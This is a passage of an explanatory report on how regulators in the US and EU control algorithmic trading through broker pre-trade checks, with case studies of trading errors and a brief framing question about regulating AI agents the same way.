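# Controls on algorithmic trading at the point of market access, and whether AI agents could be regulated the same way

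## How trading programs reach a market, and why regulators chose the point of entry

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to place and manage orders on financial markets. Its fastest form is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. By 2012 it made up about 30% of share trading in the UK and possibly more than 60% in the United States, according to the Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012). A faulty program can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices, so regulators have had to find a way to contain such errors.

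Regulators have controlled algorithmic trading mainly at the point of market access, the step at which an order passes from the trader to the exchange. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which puts duties on the brokers that give traders access. The European Union's directive on markets in financial instruments, MiFID II, has applied comparable duties since January 2018, and India wrote rules for retail investors' algorithms in 2025–26. All three regimes rely largely on the firms that orders must pass through. AI agents, which act online with little human supervision, pose a similar problem, and the trading rules are one possible model for regulating them.

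### What counts as a trading algorithm

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes its definition of algorithmic trading from MiFID II. The FCA's *algorithmic trading* entry covers any trading in which a computer algorithm sets individual parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention, so even a simple program can qualify. These parameters include whether to send the order, its timing, price and quantity, and what to do with it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a trading venue and sets none of these parameters.

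Very simple programs meet that test. The one at the centre of the 2010 flash crash, described below, was essentially told to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. A few lines of code can express that instruction. The rest of a trading system used to be harder to build, but the Government Office for Science found small and medium-sized firms selling components that buyers could assemble into systems once available only to much larger institutions. It also expected computing power to become substantially cheaper. The fastest systems are expensive because their owners use specialised chips to compete on speed, but the program itself is a file that can be copied at no cost.

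Algorithmic trading also has too many users for a regulator to monitor them all. A survey for Foresight, the UK government programme behind the same study, found that 95% of the asset managers, all of the insurers and half of the pension funds in the sample used it.

### From the program to the exchange

Suppose a hedge fund's program generates an order to buy 300 shares at $20. The fund cannot send that order to a US stock exchange in its own name. Only broker-dealers, the registered firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, may be members of an exchange, as the SEC (2010) noted when it proposed the rule. They also make up most of the subscribers to alternative trading systems, the electronic venues that compete with exchanges. The fund therefore has to send its order through a broker-dealer, under that firm's identity.

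The identity is a code, the market participant identifier, that the exchange uses to identify whose order it is receiving. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, called it a special "pass" to the markets (Schapiro (2010), in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting*). The broker-dealer whose identifier is on an order is legally responsible for that order, no matter who originated it.

How much that broker-dealer sees of the order is another matter. In traditional brokerage the customer hands the order over and the broker places it. With direct market access, the fund's program sends the order into the broker's computers, which forward it to the exchange automatically. No person at the broker need look at it, but the broker's software handles the order first and can refuse it. With sponsored access the order bypasses the broker's systems and goes straight to the exchange, sometimes through a technology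 vendor, while still carrying the broker's identifier. Some sponsored orders passed through filters on the way. Where there were no filters at all, traders spoke of "unfiltered" or naked access. (EU law uses one term, direct electronic access, for both direct market access and sponsored access.)

Customers wanted naked access mainly because it was quick. Schapiro said that skipping the checks gave a customer, often a high-frequency trader, an advantage of a fraction of a second. When the SEC (2010) adopted the final rule that November, it also listed lower commissions and fees and the secrecy of trading strategies among the attractions of routing orders electronically through or around a broker. Brokers, meanwhile, could compete for more volume. Schapiro cited an estimate that naked access carried 38% of the daily volume in US shares.

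The SEC (2010) explained in its press release on the proposal that the securities statutes and the exchanges' own rules bound the broker-dealer, but not a customer who merely used the broker-dealer's identifier and was not a broker-dealer itself. Under naked access, then, the broker-dealer had legal duties but exercised no control over the customer's orders. Schapiro compared this arrangement to lending a car to a friend who has no licence and letting the friend drive alone.

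In this report, an access point is a place that an automated program must pass through to act on others, and where a responsible party can check, refuse or stop it. A gatekeeper is the firm or body that runs an access point and is responsible for what passes through. Schapiro likewise spoke of the "vital gatekeeper functions" of broker-dealers. A broker offering naked access was legally responsible for its customers' orders but did not check them before they reached the market.

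### The market in 2010

By then a single algorithm could send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC considered what would happen if one malfunctioned and kept repeating an order of average size, 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also understood that a firm providing naked access could be unaware of what customers were trading under its identifier and unable to stop it, and that some firms relied only on their customers' assurances that controls were in place.

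The proposal of January 2010 described several accidents. On 30 September 2008, a flood of erroneous orders from one market participant drove Google's share price down by 93% at one point, and Nasdaq had to cancel many trades and adjust the closing price. In 2009, the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker, trading through it, far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the firm could not react in time, and the trading continued until the end of the day. The best-known case, in Tokyo in 2005, was caused by a person rather than an algorithm. A trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen.

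None of these episodes brought down a market. The SEC based its argument less on the losses so far than on the damage the same faults could do at higher speed. The Southwest case in particular showed that liability and a timely warning are of little use when a firm cannot cut off the orders.

The flash crash followed on 6 May 2010. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and the SEC published jointly on 30 September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company started the program mentioned above, to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program took account of recent volume but not of price or time. High-frequency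 traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales, and arbitrageurs spread the selling pressure to the stock market by buying the futures and selling shares. Within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Individual shares and funds kept falling for some minutes more. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels.

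The crash was not the reason for the market access rule, which the SEC had voted to propose on 13 January, almost four months earlier. The details of the crash don't make a strong case for the rule either. In the official account, the selling program carried out its instruction without malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues examined account-level records of trading in the E-mini over four days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Short-term intermediaries did not have the capacity to absorb the selling. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while 75,000 were for sale. A broker checking those sell orders one at a time would probably have passed every one. In its final release, the SEC used the crash to illustrate how fast and how widely prices can now move, and the crash is not evidence for much more than that.

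### What else a regulator could have done

Regulators could have set rules for the programs, the people who write them, the speed of trading, or entry to the market.

An outright ban on trading programs would have put improvements in the market at risk to prevent accidents that were rare and mostly brief. The Government Office for Science found that computer-based trading had coincided with narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, lower transaction costs for small and large investors, and more efficient prices, though it cautioned against overstating these gains. It also concluded that such trading can, in specific circumstances, produce serious instability through feedback loops.

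Licensing each program is more appealing, since a competent examiner might catch a flaw before it reached the market. Foresight assessed a milder version, a draft MiFID II provision that would have required firms to describe their algorithms to the regulator every year. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, pointed out that a full description would have to include all the code, the libraries it draws on and the software tools involved. He estimated that the exercise would cost roughly €1 billion a year if the descriptions were read carefully, though this is one expert's figure and depends heavily on how the duty is drafted. Regulators could save most of that by filing the descriptions unread, but then it is hard to see what risk the exercise would reduce. Firms also update their algorithms so often that an annual review would examine programs no longer in use. Much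 of the danger arises when many algorithms interact, which an examiner cannot find by reading each one separately. The objections other than cost hold however the duty is priced, and they apply more strongly to licensing than to notification.

A licence for authors would at least put a qualified person who can be punished behind each program. But the author is hard to identify when a firm has copied its system or assembled it from bought components. The Government Office for Science also expected that programs designed by computers might in time replace those designed by people, which would leave nobody to license. A more basic problem with both kinds of licence is that someone has to reject orders from the unlicensed, and only the broker and the exchange can do so, which means that neither kind can be enforced without control of entry.

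Slowing the market has the advantage of treating all traders alike, whatever software they use. One proposal was a minimum resting time, under which traders could not cancel an order for, say, half a second after placing it. This would make displayed prices more reliable, and slower investors might feel less cheated. The academics who advised Foresight were unanimously doubtful. A trader who cannot withdraw an outdated price can lose money to anyone faster, and will protect against that by quoting worse prices or none, especially in turbulent hours, when the market most needs quotes. Periodic auctions would remove most of the advantage of speed, but no major market relied on them alone. Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices or orders move too far, were rated much more highly, and one is generally credited with ending the flash crash. But they can fail when traders can use other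 venues, which is why the New York Stock Exchange achieved nothing when it tried to slow trading that afternoon.

The remaining option was the point of entry, where the regulator had a short list of firms to deal with. The SEC estimated that about 1,375 broker-dealers had or provided market access, 1,095 of them members of an exchange. The SEC already supervised these firms, and they were already liable for every order under their identifiers. A check on the size or price of an order requires no knowledge of the program that produced it, so it works equally well on a new algorithm and on a typing error like Mizuho's. The agency also believed that most of these firms had some automatic checks in place, so the rule would extend an existing practice to the firms that had dropped it. The rule had to bind all of them at once because brokers compete for customers, and the customers who trade most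 are often the ones who least want to be slowed down.

A broker checking orders at the point of entry can see its own customers' orders but not how they will interact with everyone else's. Foresight found the same weakness in the licensing of trading programs. Regulators therefore did not rely on entry checks alone, and virtually all major exchanges also have circuit breakers. Some scholars still want to regulate the programs themselves. Azzutti, in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, argues that trading rules have fallen further behind the technology than ever, and proposes grading AI trading systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does for AI in general. Azzutti accepts that regulators would first have to define and rank those systems without legal ambiguity. Entry checks avoid that problem because a broker can refuse an order without classifying the program that sent it.

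### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. This closely resembles the legal definition of algorithmic trading, because in both cases software decides the details of an act that affects other people, and no one reviews the act first. Agents are also easy to build. Someone with access to a capable model can use ordinary software to connect it to a web browser, an email account and a means of payment, and can then run many copies. Banning people from building agents, or requiring them to hold a licence, would run into the same difficulties as it would have with trading programs, and there would be far more builders to regulate.

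Stock exchanges, however, restricted access before trading algorithms existed. They admitted only members, which were registered firms with capital to lose. An agent that trades shares still has to go through one of these firms. An agent that posts comments, writes to strangers or signs up for services acts in an open digital environment, a network such as the web where no membership is needed and no single firm sees every action. Could regulators control entry there too, even if they could not enforce a ban on building the agents, and who would be responsible for controlling it?

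## Making the access provider answerable for every order

Regulators have to decide who checks orders, and who is liable when a bad one gets through, before they decide what to check. In US securities markets, the broker-dealer whose identifier is on an order was already liable for it, and Rule 15c3-5 required the same firm to check it.

### Who the rule covers

The rule applies to any broker-dealer with "market access", which paragraph (a) defines as the ability to trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system as a member or subscriber. This covers much more than naked access, including brokers trading with their own money and brokers placing orders that customers phoned in. Some commenters on the 2010 proposal objected that these older kinds of business were less risky. The SEC replied that a typing error or a software fault can happen on any route, and that a broker with prudent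 controls would have little to change. Other commenters wanted the wide definition because a rule limited to customers' orders would have favoured the brokers' own trading desks.

Alternative trading systems, unlike exchanges, may admit subscribers who are not broker-dealers. Under the proposal, those subscribers' orders would not have passed through any broker's checks. Commenters suggested making the subscribers register, applying the rule to them directly, or making the firm that clears their trades responsible for the checks. The SEC instead made the operator of the trading system responsible, which is itself a broker-dealer. This extended the rule to about 80 more firms, all of which the SEC already regulated, and the agency did not have to start supervising the subscribers.

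The rule covers only securities. SEC staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that it does not apply to futures contracts, so it would not have covered the E-mini trades at the centre of the flash crash.

Under paragraph (b) of Rule 15c3-5, a broker with market access must establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. This standard applies to the system as a whole, so a broker that lets one bad order through has not necessarily broken the rule, though it is still responsible for the order. The standard also lets a broker with retail clients choose different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. Paragraph (c) divides the controls into financial ones, which limit the broker's exposure and stop erroneous orders, and regulatory ones, which keep trading within securities law and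 exchange rules. A broker may delegate some of the regulatory work but none of the financial work.

Several brokers may handle the same order on its way to the exchange. Commenters feared that each would have to repeat the checks, but the SEC confirmed that only the broker with market access has duties under the rule. The New York Stock Exchange had argued for holding that broker responsible even when its customer is another broker, because an exchange needs a specific party to pursue over each order and cannot be expected to look up the regulatory status of whoever is behind it.

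### Direct and exclusive control

Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker with market access. The broker's own staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and only they may decide to change the settings. If a hedge fund reaches its credit limit, it cannot raise the limit itself, and the software supplier can do so only if the broker instructs it to in that particular case.

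The SEC wrote this paragraph of the rule to stop brokers from leaving the controls to their customers or outside suppliers. The agency reasoned that a customer in charge of the checks on its own orders would be "policing itself". Some commenters replied that customers' technology could be just as good as anyone else's. One suggested that a broker might buy its customer's system and then lock the customer out of it. Another warned that the delay from independent checks could destroy some traders' business models.

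The SEC accepted that some customers had sophisticated and effective tools, but it still barred brokers from relying on technology that a customer or its affiliates had designed, built or maintained. The drawback is that the firm running a strategy often knows best what abnormal behaviour would look like. The rule partly offsets this by letting customers run their own stricter checks in addition to the broker's.

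A broker may get the software from a vendor, an exchange or another broker instead of writing it, provided that the supplier is independent of the customer in substance. A vendor that shares no owner with the customer can still fail this test if it has a material business relationship with the customer that could interfere with its work for the broker. The broker has to investigate the supplier's independence and cannot just take the customer's word for it. It also cannot rely on an exchange's assurance that the exchange's own tools work. SEC staff later said that a broker could place its controls on the customer's premises if it rigorously monitored their security.

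Exclusive control has one narrow exception. Suppose a small broker sends all its clients' orders through a larger one that is a member of the exchange. The small broker can tell whether one client is buying from itself to create a false impression of activity, or whether another is barred from trading a particular share, but the larger broker may see only a single pooled account. Paragraph (d)(1) therefore lets the larger broker allocate specific regulatory controls to the smaller one by written contract, after a thorough review. The recipient must be a registered broker-dealer with better access to the ultimate customer and its trading information. Staff added that a broker trading for its own account does not qualify, which makes sense because it would be checking itself.

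Under paragraph (d)(2), the larger broker remains responsible for the whole system even after it contracts the task to the smaller firm. The SEC expects the broker to keep reviewing the smaller firm's work and to end the arrangement if the work is poor.

### The chief executive's signature

Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its market access business at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The firm keeps the certificate in its records, and examiners can ask for it.

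Commenters disliked the requirement to have the chief executive sign more than most of the others. Some wanted a chief risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. One said that a chief executive is unlikely to understand computerised controls and would need a consultant, at $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC estimated that the chief executive would spend about five hours a year on the work, assuming specialists did the rest.

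Five hours is not enough to examine a trading system, so the signature is weak evidence that the controls work. But it makes it hard for the head of the firm to say later that market access was someone else's responsibility. The SEC wanted the most senior manager to be responsible, and it hoped the requirement would make the business side talk to the compliance staff. RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules, divides the work among more people. At a firm that trades by algorithm, risk managers write an annual validation report, internal auditors examine it, and senior management approves it.

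### The European version

EU law puts more emphasis on the client. Article 17(5) of MiFID II prohibits direct electronic access without controls and makes the provider responsible for ensuring that its clients comply with the directive and the venue's rules. The provider and client must sign an agreement under which the provider remains responsible for this.

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out what the provider has to find out before it connects anyone. The provider must look into:

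- who owns and governs the client, and who there deals with errors
- which strategies it plans to use and how much it expects to trade
- its systems and controls
- its trading history, and its disciplinary record where one is available
- whether it can meet its financial obligations.

Each year the provider reassesses the client's systems in proportion to the risk and considers changes such as new owners or weaker finances. Rule 15c3-5 contains no comparable list, but the SEC expects brokers to study a customer's business, finances and trading patterns before setting a credit limit.

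RTS 6 requires the provider's controls to be separate from the client's own. Every order must pass through the provider's controls, and only the provider may set or change the limits. These requirements are close to the SEC's standard of "direct and exclusive control", but RTS 6 has no equivalent of the SEC's detailed test of a software supplier's independence.

The client's responsibility depends on its legal status. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, explains the difference in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). An authorised investment firm is directly responsible for its own algorithmic trading, and the access provider must also ensure that the firm complies. If the client is not an investment firm subject to MiFID II, the provider is solely responsible.

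This second arrangement has recently become more important. Under the earlier rules, which the Council of the EU restated in the text of a 2024 amendment, people trading on their own account generally needed no authorisation unless they used direct electronic access. Clients from outside the EU needed none under MiFID II even if they used such access. The amendment removed the requirement for EU clients as well. According to its preamble, available on EUR-Lex, the provider's "gatekeeper function" is effective, so it is unnecessary to bring the clients under the directive. Member states had until 29 September 2025 to apply the change, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2024).

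Equal treatment of EU and foreign clients is a good argument for the amendment. The claim that gatekeeping is effective is less convincing. In a joint review that began in 2024, ESMA and the national regulators found that most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. At about the same time, the EU was relying more heavily on access providers' controls.

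An investment firm that buys or outsources trading software remains fully responsible for its obligations under RTS 6, and must know enough about the software to meet them. ESMA adds that the firm must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm with no direct control over a supplier's system may meet certain technical requirements by having the supplier promise compliance in a contract. This gives the firm a claim against the supplier, but the regulator will still hold the firm responsible. The rule also puts indirect pressure on suppliers to document their products, because a careful firm will not buy from one that refuses.

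### Why brokers have a reason to check

If a client cannot pay for what its program has bought, its broker bears the loss first, as Southwest Securities did in 2009. The SEC gave this immediate financial risk as one reason for leaving brokers in charge of the controls. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because they considered it too dangerous, but the SEC feared that competition would eventually pressure them into offering it.

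A broker's own interest gives it good reason to stop an order that the client cannot afford, but much less reason to stop a wealthy client's faulty program from pushing a price down, because other investors bear most of that loss. The regulator has to provide the threat that deters this second kind of harm. The SEC can suspend or revoke the registration that a broker needs to stay in business, but the author of a trading program usually has no licence that it could take away.

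Brokers also know their clients, or can insist on knowing them, so they can set a limit that suits a particular fund. They know less when the client is another broker with its own customers, which is why the exception for allocating controls exists.

The SEC estimated that compliance would cost the 1,375 firms about $114 million at the start and $113 million a year after that, or a little over $80,000 per firm each time. Several commenters estimated that a single firm would pay $1 million a year or more. The agency answered that its figures were averages and that most brokers already came close to complying. It accepted that small brokers might merge and that trading might become more expensive, but it considered these effects justified by the benefit of ending unfiltered access.

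### Putting the duty on the exchange or the author

Several commenters in 2010 thought exchanges were better placed than brokers to run at least some of the checks. They argued that an exchange receives all its members' orders and can treat them alike, and that it knows its own trading halts and special order types better than any broker does. They also argued that exchanges profit from the trading and so could fairly share the burden. The SEC agreed that checks at the exchange were useful. It let brokers use them if the brokers controlled the settings, and it left exchanges free to add their own. But it insisted that brokers be responsible "in the first instance".

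The agency's reply added little to that, but its guidance on credit limits contains a stronger argument. Suppose a client has a limit of $1 million and trades on five venues. A broker that relies on separate checks at each venue could set a limit of $200,000 at each one, but could not move the unused part of one limit to another. Each venue sees only the orders sent to it. A firm that sees all the client's orders can apply the full limit wherever the client trades.

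The US futures regulator, the CFTC, first tried to put duties on traders and later turned to the exchanges. In 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required firms trading by algorithm on their own account to register with it, according to *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the plan in June 2020, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), a report from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The final rules of January 2021 instead require futures exchanges to run pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, according to the summary in Justia's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission January 11, 2021* (2021). Shares trade in many places at once, but a futures contract usually trades on only one exchange,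 so the problem of splitting a limit between venues is smaller. This makes the exchange a more reasonable choice for running the controls in futures than in shares.

One reason to put the duty on a program's author is that the author understands the program and can repair it. But an author who has sold a program does not know how much the buyer can afford to lose, may not know how the buyer has configured it, and cannot stop an order on its way to the market. US rules do cover some authors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers under the SEC. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the SEC approved a FINRA requirement in 2016 that certain people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register. The requirement applies to people associated with member firms, so it too depends on the broker and does not extend to an independent software company.

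### One faulty algorithm, four parties

Suppose a software company in Singapore sells a trading algorithm to a small, unlicensed firm in Lisbon that trades only its own money. The Lisbon firm connects to an exchange in Paris through a broker in Frankfurt. The algorithm then misreads a price and starts sending the same buy order over and over.

The Singapore company only supplied the program, so it has no duties under MiFID II. It owes the Lisbon firm whatever their contract provides. But the program had to include pre-trade controls equivalent to those in RTS 6, because the Frankfurt broker may not let clients use third-party software without them.

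The Lisbon firm answers to the broker under their written agreement. EU market abuse law also applies to the firm directly, as it does to anyone who trades. But the broker alone is responsible to regulators for the firm's compliance with the algorithmic trading rules.

The broker in Frankfurt had to vet the Lisbon firm and must be able to cut it off. The broker's own controls should now catch the repeated orders. If they fail, the German regulator will pursue the broker, and it is no defence that the mistake was made in Singapore. The broker may try to recover its losses from the Lisbon firm, which may in turn have a claim against the software company.

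The Paris exchange must allow only authorised investment firms and banks to provide direct electronic access. Its rules must state when it will suspend or end that access. A broker that uses the exchange's order checks as its own is still responsible for whether they work.

A licence would make the Lisbon firm responsible too, but the broker would remain responsible. If the Lisbon firm lets other traders use its connection, the broker is also responsible for them, although RTS 6 requires it only to tell their orders apart, not to know who they are. ESMA's *Suitability checks and controls of DEA provider* (2017) closes most of this gap by barring the broker from serving such traders unless it can make all the information about them available to the exchange's regulator, in this case the French one.

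## Checking each order before it is sent

A pre-trade control compares each order with a limit the broker set in advance and blocks the order if it breaks the limit. Software has to make the comparison, because a fast trading program can send a thousand more orders in the time a person takes to read one. Rule 15c3-5(c) in the US and Article 15 of RTS 6 in the EU both list such checks. The US list mostly describes the results required, such as preventing erroneous orders, while the EU list names the specific controls a firm must install.

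| Check | What it stops | Rule 15c3-5(c) | RTS 6, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital threshold | Orders that would take a client or the firm past its total limit | Yes, (c)(1)(i) | Yes, 15(4) and (5) |
| Price collar | Orders too far from the market price | Yes, (c)(1)(ii) | Yes, 15(1)(a) |
| Maximum order value | Single orders for too much money | Yes, as a size limit, (c)(1)(ii) | Yes, 15(1)(b) |
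| Maximum order volume | Single orders for too many shares | Yes, as a size limit, (c)(1)(ii) | Yes, 15(1)(c) |
| Duplicate-order check | Accidental repeats of an earlier order | Yes, (c)(1)(ii) | Not by name |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | Not by name | Yes, 15(1)(d) |
| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that has run too many times | Not by name | Yes, 15(3) |
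| Permission check | Orders that the trader or client has no authority to place | Yes, (c)(2)(ii) and (iii) | Yes, 15(5) |

The US rule does not mention message limits or throttles, but it calls for brokers to check price and size over short periods as well as order by order, and a broker can hardly run checks over a period without counting orders.

### How the checks work

A credit threshold caps the total amount that a client can have at stake through the broker. The SEC expects the broker to set one for each client, a capital threshold for its own trading, and narrower limits for particular sectors or shares where appropriate. One commenter wanted brokers to count only executed trades, which would have blocked further orders only after the client had exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because exposure can build up too quickly. Under both regimes, an order counts as soon as it goes to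 the market. Counting every order in full overstates the risk of traders who post thousands of orders and expect only a few to execute. The SEC therefore lets a broker discount open orders by their likelihood of execution, if it keeps checking that the model behind the discount is accurate.

A price collar refuses orders priced too far from the market, and the limits on value and volume cap the money and the number of shares in a single order. A firm needs all three, because one can catch a mistake that another misses. In an example from the SEC, a trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000 and the mistaken one is for fewer shares, so the value and volume limits would let it through, but a collar would stop it. Mizuho's trader also swapped price and quantity in 2005, this time entering too many shares at too low a price. The total value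 was again unchanged, but either a collar or a sensible volume limit would have caught the error.

Duplicate-order checks detect repeats of a recent order. They are hard to design because a program that splits a large trade into equal pieces sends identical orders on purpose. Some commenters asked the SEC to drop the requirement for these checks or make it more flexible. The agency kept it but allowed brokers to consider a customer's type and usual trading patterns.

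An incident at Citigroup's London broker in May 2021 showed what can happen without a duplicate-order check. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the largest banks and investment firms, describes it in a penalty decision, *Final Notice* (2024). Four months before the incident, staff had asked for the removal of some checks that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off the duplicate-order check, along with checks on volume and price. When a client's order later went wrong, Citigroup's software sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange, which noticed the problem before Citigroup did. The software had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff cancelled the original one. Citigroup's monitoring team received no alert because the disabled duplicate-order check would have triggered it.

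A message limit counts new orders, changes and cancellations. It can catch a program that keeps placing and cancelling the same order, even if the program never buys anything and so never comes near its credit limit. The repeated-execution throttle in RTS 6 counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of runs, the system must shut the strategy off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

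Permission checks require no judgement about the market. A broker must block orders for options if it is not qualified to trade them, and it must block a customer's orders for any share that the customer may not trade. The SEC also requires automatic checks for rules that a broker can comply with only before sending an order, such as those on trading halts and on locating shares before selling them short.

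### A runaway program with and without limits

The SEC's example of a malfunctioning algorithm, described earlier, shows how these checks work together. The program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at the market price of $20, or $6,000. It therefore commits $6 million every second and $720 million in two minutes. Limits on the size and price of single orders would not help, since each order is ordinary.

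Suppose the broker has set this client's exposure limit at $5 million and counts the full value of every order toward it. The software accepts 833 orders, worth $4,998,000, and refuses the 834th. The program reaches that point in 0.83 seconds, before anyone could have reacted. The client may still lose money on almost $5 million of unwanted shares, but the broker has avoided more than 99% of the exposure.

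Used alone, a throttle of 50 orders a second would slow the program to $300,000 a second. Over two minutes it would still send 6,000 orders worth $36 million, down from $720 million without the throttle but more than seven times the client's $5 million limit. With both the throttle and the exposure limit, the program would take almost 17 seconds to reach $5 million. RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring systems to produce alerts within five seconds. After five seconds the program would have committed $1.5 million, and staff would have more than 11 seconds to stop it before it reached the limit. If each order counted as one run, a repeated-execution throttle set at 100 runs would halt the program at its original speed after a tenth of a second and $600,000 of orders.

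An exposure limit of $1 billion would not stop the program, which would not reach it in two minutes. A limit of $50,000 would stop the program after eight orders, but it would also block an ordinary $100,000 purchase. If the client were buying one share and selling another as a hedge, the limit might block the second trade and leave the client with more risk than before. A limit of 50 orders a second is more than enough for a pension fund but may be far too low for a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices to buy and sell and has to update them as prices move.

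Discounting open orders can also weaken a limit. If a broker assumes that only 5% of a market maker's orders will execute, it counts each $6,000 order as $300. The $5 million limit then allows about 16,667 open orders with a full value of $100 million. The 5% assumption may be reasonable on a normal day, but it is most likely to fail when the broker most needs the limit, because a sudden price move could execute most of those orders at once.

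### Choosing the limits

Merrill Lynch had the right checks but set the limits too high. It checked each order's quantity, value and limit price and looked for duplicates, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. Senior managers in the business units chose many of the thresholds. In July 2011, most orders from one unit had a limit of $250 million each.

Merrill Lynch allowed a single order of 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), which links the firm's weak limits to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one of them, a trader feared that an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko might not go through, and entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first. The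 price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second. Fortune (2016) reported that Merrill's control would have allowed an order for 10 million shares. The firm paid a $12.5 million penalty. After the SEC began its investigation, the firm cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests that the old limits had little to do with its real business.

A better way to set limits is to start from the client's resources and its normal trading in each share. RTS 6 requires firms to base market and credit limits on factors such as their capital, trading strategy and experience with algorithms, and to adjust the limits as prices and liquidity change. ESMA expects firms to document their method, use quantitative data, and take account of the type of algorithm and the trading venue. It also tells them to allow for the trading signals that AI models generate. Firms should record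 how often each control is triggered, to help identify limits that are too loose or too tight. They should test the controls before use, after major changes, and after any incident that suggests a fault.

Both regimes prevent clients from raising their own limits, but the firm's own traders may also want higher limits. ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance departments to set the limits together. RTS 6 lets a firm release a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

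Citigroup's practice was looser. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit in a system that quotes prices to clients. They made them without the required approval, which, according to the PRA, they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but a limit that traders can change as part of their normal work offers little protection against their mistakes.

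Poorly chosen limits remain a problem in the United States too. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that, in its latest findings, FINRA identified firms that set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds and could not show why they had chosen them.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and split orders

A hard block is a limit a trader cannot override, and a soft block is a warning a trader can dismiss. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory for firms under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft blocks. The soft block should have a lower threshold, so that the trader gets a warning before the order reaches the hard limit. For example, a firm might warn the trader at $5 million and block the order at $20 million.

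A limit that the trading desk can override is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Traders also may not get around a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A colleague's consent is not enough without a thorough review of the limit that involves risk management and compliance.

People get used to clicking away soft blocks, so ESMA recommends that dismissing one take some effort, such as retyping the order details. It also recommends that repeated warnings alert the staff who monitor trading. These measures slow down legitimate trades, but traders may dismiss a warning without looking at the order if doing so takes no effort.

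Algorithmic trading programs also normally split a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, to avoid moving the price too much. Suppose a trader means to sell $5 million of shares but types $500 million, and the program splits the order into 5,000 child orders of $100,000 each. If the firm checks only the child orders against a limit of $10 million, all of them will pass. ESMA says checking child orders alone does not meet its expectations, and firms must check the parent order as well.

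They also need to keep a running total. If the trader correctly types $5 million but the program gets stuck in a loop, it may send its 50 child orders over and over. The parent order and each child order are within their limits, so only a check on the cumulative amount would stop the 51st child order. This kind of fault nearly destroyed the US broker Knight Capital in 2012.

Rejecting an order does not help if staff treat the rejection as a technical problem to work around. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price and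 cost the firm $2.7 million. Splitting the order was legitimate because the client's trade was genuine, but nobody responded to the rejection by finding out what the order was for.

### The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022

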